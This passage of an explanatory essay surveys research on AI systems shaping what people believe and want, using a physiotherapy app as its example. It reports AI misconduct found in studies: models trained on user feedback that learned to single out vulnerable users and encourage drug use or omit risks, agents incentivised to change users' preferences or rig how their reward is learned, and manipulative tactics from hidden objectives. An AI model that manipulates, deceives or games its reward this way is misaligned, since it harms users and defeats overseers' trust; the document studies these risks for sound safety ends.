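Adding the tactics did not detectably change how often people switched, but it may have made the manipulation easier to notice. In the purchase scenarios, 29% of people who used the assistant with tactics mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13% of those who used the one with only a hidden objective. Most people still called both assistants helpful.

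The trial doesn't show how much a model of the individual contributes. Every assistant, including the neutral one, received the participant's personality scores, and the two manipulative ones also had instructions to reason about the person's beliefs and weaknesses. The products were imaginary and unbranded, so people had little besides the assistant to go on. Nobody lost money by choosing badly, and people spending their own savings might have checked more.

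### Does knowing the individual help?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured the value of tailoring separately. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In one method of tailoring, the model's prompt included the person's initial rating and their reasons for it. In others, the researchers trained models with this information and nine other facts about the person, such as age and party.

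Tailoring added 0.43 points on average, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and none of the methods added more than one point in any of the experiments. A model with the simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 points. Here is how tailoring compares with other changes:

| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Tailoring to the person | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.59 |
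| Instruction to give facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies by predicted effect, open models | 2.32 |

The experiment in the last row also used a model of people, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This made a small open model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. Models that companies had already trained extensively gained less, 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their possible replies were too similar for the choice to matter.

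Predicting how people in general respond helped more than knowing facts about the person in the conversation, at least for open models. This may be partly because the models without tailoring soon got information about the person from the conversation itself, which typically lasted seven turns and let people explain what they thought. The experiments therefore measure only the value of information given in advance.

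Another likely reason is that a model can offer many arguments in one conversation, and will probably include the one that matters to a particular person. Persuasion rose by about 0.30 points for each additional factual claim, and one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use evidence. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

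Suppose a clinic has equal numbers of the three types of physiotherapy patient. A message about the future raises exercise from 38% of evenings to 82% for the impatient patients only, and accurate information does the same for the misinformed ones only. Sending everyone the same message raises the average to 53%. Matching the message to the patient raises it to 67%, but so does sending everyone both messages, as long as neither weakens the other.

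Tailoring should matter more when an agent can't do everything at once. If the clinic can afford only one intervention per patient, or if patients stop reading after the first message, the difference between 53% and 67% applies again. A chatbot trying to persuade people about politics has neither limit, so the 0.43 points don't show how much a physiotherapy agent would gain from finding out which of the three patients it has.

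## Preferences that change and people who react to being modelled

The steering experiments mostly took people's goals as given, and few of the participants knew that a program was responding to their choices. Either condition may not hold for an agent in daily use. Over a few months, a physiotherapy app could change how much a patient cares about recovering. A patient who has worked out how the app makes decisions could take that into account when choosing what to do.

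### When an agent can change what someone wants

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* extends the Markov decision process to people whose reward function can change. A dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) has the usual states and actions, plus a set of cognitive states. A cognitive state $\theta$ covers everything that affects how the person rates events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each one has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The agent's action $a_t$ can alter the outside world and the person together:

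$$P(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The same event can therefore get two scores, depending on which version of the person rates it. This doesn't matter if one policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. If no such policy exists, the paper calls the problem normatively ambiguous, and somebody has to decide which version's scores to use.

Suppose a patient wants to recover. Each evening the app can send nothing, coach the patient through a session, or send a reassuring message that a stiff shoulder is nothing to worry about. One reassuring message makes the patient content with the shoulder as it is, and the patient then stays content. The two versions of the patient rate each evening like this:

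| What the app does | Patient who wants to recover | Patient who is content |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Coaching | 2 | −2 |
| Reassurance | −4 | 3 |

Over 30 evenings, a patient who wants to recover throughout gives coaching messages ratings that total 60. If the app sends reassurance instead, the patient rates the first message −4, because they still want to recover when they receive it. They rate the other 29 messages 3 each, for a total of 83. An app that maximises its total rating will therefore talk the patient out of wanting to recover.

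The app's best choice depends on how far ahead it plans. Over six evenings, coaching earns 12 and reassurance 11, so an app that plans less than a week ahead would coach. From eight evenings on, reassurance earns more. The paper proves more generally that if the person's new preferences are easier to satisfy on average, a sufficiently long horizon always creates an incentive to bring them about.

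If the shoulder couldn't recover and the messages helped the patient accept that, most people would want the app to send them, even though every number in the table could stay the same. The paper makes this point about its own example, in which an AI can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist who then enjoys conspiracy content. The same mathematics can also describe a case where the influence looks desirable, so the formal model can't be used to determine which changes are legitimate.

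### Whose scores should count

The paper compares eight objectives. Here is what each would have the app do over 30 evenings, if the patient would have gone on wanting to recover without the app:

| Objective | Whose scores count | App's choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The patient as they are each evening | Reassure | Favours making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The patient at the end | Reassure | Ignores what they wanted earlier |
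| Initial reward | The patient at the start | Coach | Holds people to old goals |
| Natural shifts | The patient as they would have become without the app | Coach | Gives no credit for helping people improve their goals |
| Constrained real-time | The patient each evening, with preferences kept on their natural course | Coach | May allow little beyond inaction |
| Myopic | The patient tonight, ignoring later evenings | Coach | Misses delayed harm |
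| Privileged | One version that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Somebody has to justify the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every version | Nothing | Often allows only inaction |

Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come closest to real-time reward. Standard chatbot training on human comparisons resembles final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. Under final reward, the app would choose reassurance even if it had only one evening, because reassurance makes the patient content, and a content patient rates that evening 3 instead of 2.

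Judging by the initial reward function works in this example, but if the patient had installed the app while content, the app would keep sending reassurance indefinitely and undo any later change of mind. The paper calls this reward lock-in. The same objective can also push people away from the preferences it is supposed to serve. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one even though he hated it.

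The way preferences would change without the system isn't always a good guide either. If patients without the app tend to give up hope after two weeks, an app that followed this natural shift would coach them for two weeks and then switch to reassurance. Myopic objectives remove the incentive for slow campaigns to change preferences, but not the incentive for clickbait, which raises engagement now and reduces trust later.

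ParetoUD is the paper's own proposal. It allows only policies that every version of the person rates at least as highly as the agent doing nothing:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{nothing}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

Among these policies, the rule picks one that can't be improved for one version of a person without making it worse for another. For our patient, coaching fails because the version who is content dislikes it, and no mixture of coaching and reassurance satisfies both versions. So the app does nothing for a patient who asked for help, because the rule gives a veto to the content version, which will exist only if the app creates it.

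In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that an agent can't avoid influencing people's preferences, because people form them partly through interaction. They cite evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if they had no strong preference before, and that the wording of a question can change the answer. Schools and public health campaigns also shape preferences on purpose. Kanwal and Tran therefore propose governing how preferences change. Among other conditions, the person should endorse the change on reflection, the change should rest on accurate beliefs, and manipulation should be limited. This approach is closer than any of the eight objectives to how a good physiotherapist treats a patient, but it still needs tests that someone can apply.

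### Learning processes that an agent can rig

The DR-MDP treats the person's possible reward functions as known. An agent that has to ask about them can influence the answers, even if the person hasn't changed. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while maximising it. Such an agent can gain by learning the reward function that is easiest to satisfy.

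They describe a learning process by the probability it gives to each reward function $R$ after a complete history $h$ of actions and observations. The process is unriggable if, from any point on, the agent's policy $\pi$ makes no difference to the reward function it should expect to end up with:

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R \;\;\text{is the same for every } \pi$$

A stronger property is being uninfluenceable, which means that the agent only discovers facts about its environment $\mu$ that were settled beforehand:

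$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

In one example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on the answer of whichever parent the child asks. Banking is easier and gives a reward of 10, compared with 1 for medicine. If the parents are sure to agree, asking either of them reveals the same answer, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, banking is equally likely whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. The child can still influence the result, because the choice of parent decides the career whenever the two would disagree.

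Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can change the rule so that it earns the reward if its side loses. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will change the rule, since losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

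Riggable processes can also make an agent avoid learning. In a small simulated world, an agent knew that both parents would say "doctor" if asked. Until it asked, it gave equal weight to the two careers, doctor and banker, so it went straight for the banker's money without asking. It earned 4.9 by its own count but −0.1 under the right reward function, when 0.9 was possible. A physiotherapy app scored on the patient's stated goals could similarly stop asking about them, or ask just after a painful session.

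Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to base the agent's goal on a counterfactual answer. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write down in an hour can write down the reward itself. It gains nothing by doing so if its target is what the person would have written had the agent never been switched on. For the physiotherapy app, the target would be the goal the patient would have stated without the app. But somebody has to estimate that goal, and the patient can't revise it using anything they learned through the app. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Patients should be able to change their goals whenever they like, so the app's designers will probably have to accept some risk of rigging and limit it in other ways.

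### Evidence from chatbots and feeds

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In therapy-style conversations, some users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the risks.

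The obvious fixes did not work well. Mixing safety data into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The descriptions of vulnerable users suggested fairly directly that they were gullible, which probably made them easier to identify than real vulnerable people.

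Companies have used real feedback of this kind. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether users of the Meta AI chatbot will give a reply a "Love" reaction. The developers combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and noticed that the "Love" model sometimes penalised appropriate refusals.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for related harms, namely the potential to distort a user's beliefs, lead to value judgements that aren't really the user's own, or result in actions that conflict with the user's values. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common severe type, but it appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or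 severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users later regretted sending personal messages that the assistant had written for them. In most cases, though, the researchers could see only the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next.

Social media feeds provide better evidence on lasting change. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people already on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved views on policy priorities and current events 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions. Among people already on the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that people keep following accounts they found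 through the algorithm after it is switched off. The two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so they may also differ in how easily their views shift.

The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, a set of experiments on YouTube, found only minimal shifts in attitudes after people watched a few recommended videos. Feeds therefore seem more likely to change opinions about current events than deeper loyalties, at least over weeks. Neither study shows an algorithm changing people because doing so made them easier to please, which is the danger in a DR-MDP.

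A recommender can also make the effects of a temporary influence last longer. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a platform ran a campaign for a socially beneficial purpose. The recommender learned from how people behaved during the campaign, and their engagement with the platform stayed higher after the campaign ended. A physiotherapy app that learns from a week of unusually strong encouragement could similarly treat that week's behaviour as the patient's normal preferences.

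### People who know their choices are being read

Reward inference usually assumes that people choose as they would if nobody were watching. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, simulate what happens when this assumption fails. A buyer walks to an apple or an orange and eats it. The seller sees which fruit the buyer chose and how far away it was, then sets a price for each fruit. The buyer then has to buy one. If a naive buyer walks 8 steps for an apple, the seller infers that apples are worth at least 8 to this buyer and charges just under 8.

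A buyer who anticipates this will distort the first choice, taking a nearby apple even when they prefer oranges, because going for the orange would raise its price. A seller who expects the trick learns almost nothing when a buyer takes a nearby apple, but treats a long walk to an apple as strong evidence that the buyer prefers apples. A buyer who anticipates that reaction can do little to deceive the seller.

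Alon and colleagues measure how much a buyer's choice reveals by the mutual information between preferences and choices, which falls when buyers become strategic. They measure how much the seller relies on that choice by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the seller's beliefs before and after it, which falls when sellers become suspicious. The buyers deceive because they model the seller and have opposed interests, not because anyone programmed them to.

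The same thing could happen at a clinic that watches patients for one evening and then offers vouchers to those who seem reluctant. Suppose half of the patients are keen and exercise on 82% of evenings, and the other half are reluctant and exercise on 38%. One evening then provides 0.15 bits of information about a patient's type, out of the one bit needed to be certain. If the keen patients hear about the vouchers and exercise on only half of evenings, this falls to 0.01 bits. A skipped evening should then raise the probability that a patient is reluctant from 50% to only 55%, instead of 77%. Honest reluctant patients lose most, because the clinic no longer has much reason to believe them.

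The buyers and sellers were simulated, but there is evidence that real people change their behaviour too. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), people played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects it. Across five studies, people behaved differently when they knew their choices would train AI. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a university news article, reports that the change continued after the reason for it had gone. It also notes that participants' motives are unclear, and that training an AI may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. Rotterdam School of Management (2025) describes research in which people assessed by an AI tried to appear more analytical and less intuitive because they thought an AI would value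 that.

These people weren't bargaining against the AI, so conflicts of interest aren't the only cause of distorted choices, but removing them should still help. If a clinic gives every patient the same voucher, or bases offers on a physiotherapist's examination, patients have less reason to skip sessions just to influence what they're offered.

### Four tests for influence

Manipulation has no agreed definition. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats it as persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. On this view, the process itself wrongs people, even if the outcome is good. It also harms them if it works and the result is against their interests.

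How often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much it influences people need separate measurements. Akbulut and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations about public policy and counted replies with manipulative features, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Such features appeared in 8.8% of replies when the model had only the goal, and in 30.3% when it also had instructions to manipulate. But using manipulative features more often didn't consistently make the model more influential.

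Four questions can help someone judge a particular agent. None of them is enough alone, and philosophers disagree about each.

**Is the influence open?** Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which suggests that disclosure would prevent it. Critics reply that a guilt trip can be obvious and still manipulative. Michael Klenk, for instance, argues that manipulators are careless about giving people good reasons, whether or not they hide what they do. It is also unclear what the agent has to disclose. A patient can read every message from an app without knowing that the app has classified them as impatient and sends the messages for that reason. Users' impressions are a poor substitute for disclosure, since most participants in the trial by Sabour and colleagues found the assistants with hidden objectives helpful.

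**Would the person endorse it if they knew how it worked?** Deciding whether to ask the person before or after the change is difficult. The content patient will endorse the messages that made them content. Jon Elster compared such cases to the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Donald Bruckner defends many preferences of this kind as rational if the person endorses them on reflection, which seems right for someone whose shoulder really can't recover. Asking beforehand avoids relying on approval that the change itself produced, but it would rule out some changes that people are later glad of. Requiring approval both before and after is safer, but it shares some of ParetoUD's excessive caution.

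There is also disagreement about what a person's own values are. Sharma and colleagues judge authenticity against the deeper principles that guide someone across situations. But if Kanwal and Tran are right that people construct many of their preferences as they go, a person may have no settled view to compare against, particularly on something they have never thought about.

**Does it correct beliefs or exploit errors?** Robert Noggle's account of manipulation centres on putting people into a faulty mental state. That clearly separates giving accurate information from giving a false warning, but many interventions do neither. Making exercises gentler changes the task, and awarding game points can use one human tendency to offset another. Some influence exploits errors and still helps. In Li and Yin's experiment, for example, altered explanations made people's decisions more accurate. Someone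 who cares mainly about outcomes could accept those explanations, but they would count as manipulation under Akbulut and colleagues' definition. Answering the question also requires the agent to tell an error from an unusual goal, which it can't do from behaviour alone.

**Does the system have an incentive to influence?** *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* defines this precisely. An objective creates an incentive to influence if, under all of the agent's best policies, the person's reward function develops differently than it would if the agent did nothing. Philosophers usually think of manipulation as intentional, and it is unclear whether software has intentions. A test based on incentives avoids that question. But it doesn't separate good influence from bad, because a teacher also has an incentive to influence pupils. It also misses accidental influence, since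 a feed could shift people's politics even if the shift didn't improve its performance on its objective.

### What EU law prohibits

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban, with the same harm requirement, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

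The ban covers systems that have this effect as well as those designed for it, so a company can't defend itself just by saying that an optimiser found the technique unprompted. The harm requirement narrows the ban considerably, and the reward schedules that cost participants a few cents would almost certainly be legal. Akbulut and colleagues argue that developers should also measure manipulative behaviour directly, because they need to assess a model before it can harm anyone, and because small harms to many individuals can add up.

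According to the Act's preamble, these bans should not affect lawful medical treatment, including physical rehabilitation, if it follows the applicable law and medical standards, such as obtaining the patient's explicit consent. A physiotherapy agent is therefore on fairly secure legal ground if a clinic prescribes it and the patient consents to the kinds of influence it uses. This protection does not cover a wellness app that talks users out of treatment to keep their ratings high, and lasting damage to a shoulder could well count as significant harm.

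### Judging the physiotherapy agent

The first three questions apply to each thing the app might do:

| Intervention | Open? | Would an informed patient endorse it? | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate information about the exercises | Yes | Very probably | Corrects beliefs |
| Gentler exercises | Yes | Very probably, if they work as well | Makes the task easier |
| Message about life after recovery | Yes, if the app explains why it sends it | Yes, if recovery is their goal | Counteracts impatience |
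| Badge with no lasting value | The badge is, but its purpose may not be | Not if they have little to gain | Relies on a momentary feeling |
| Reassurance chosen to raise ratings | No | Perhaps only after it has worked | Replaces the goal |

The message about recovery is acceptable only if it is accurate. An app rewarded for completed sessions could learn to exaggerate the benefits, and the message would then work by creating a false belief. The clinic should therefore approve the claims in advance and let the app choose only from those.

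If the app's score includes ratings or time spent in the app, the best policy may be to change what the patient wants. If the score is instead based on shoulder movement, as measured by a physiotherapist, the app gains nothing by making the patient content with a stiff shoulder. That score still rewards pushing a patient who has good reasons to stop, so the app also needs a limit on how often it may prompt someone who has said no.

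The physiotherapist, not the app, should ask about the patient's goals, at times fixed in advance. The app then can't control whether or when the patient is asked, although it can still influence the answer. To find out whether it does, the clinic could randomly give some consenting patients ordinary care without the app and compare the two groups' stated goals after six weeks. It should do this before launching the app widely, because the experiment on X suggests that switching a system off may not reverse its effects.

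If a patient using the app says in week four that they want to stop, the reason could be impatience, something they have learned about the exercises, or an effect of the app. Their choices so far can't show which. The app should immediately stop prompting them, and the physiotherapist can ask why at the next appointment.
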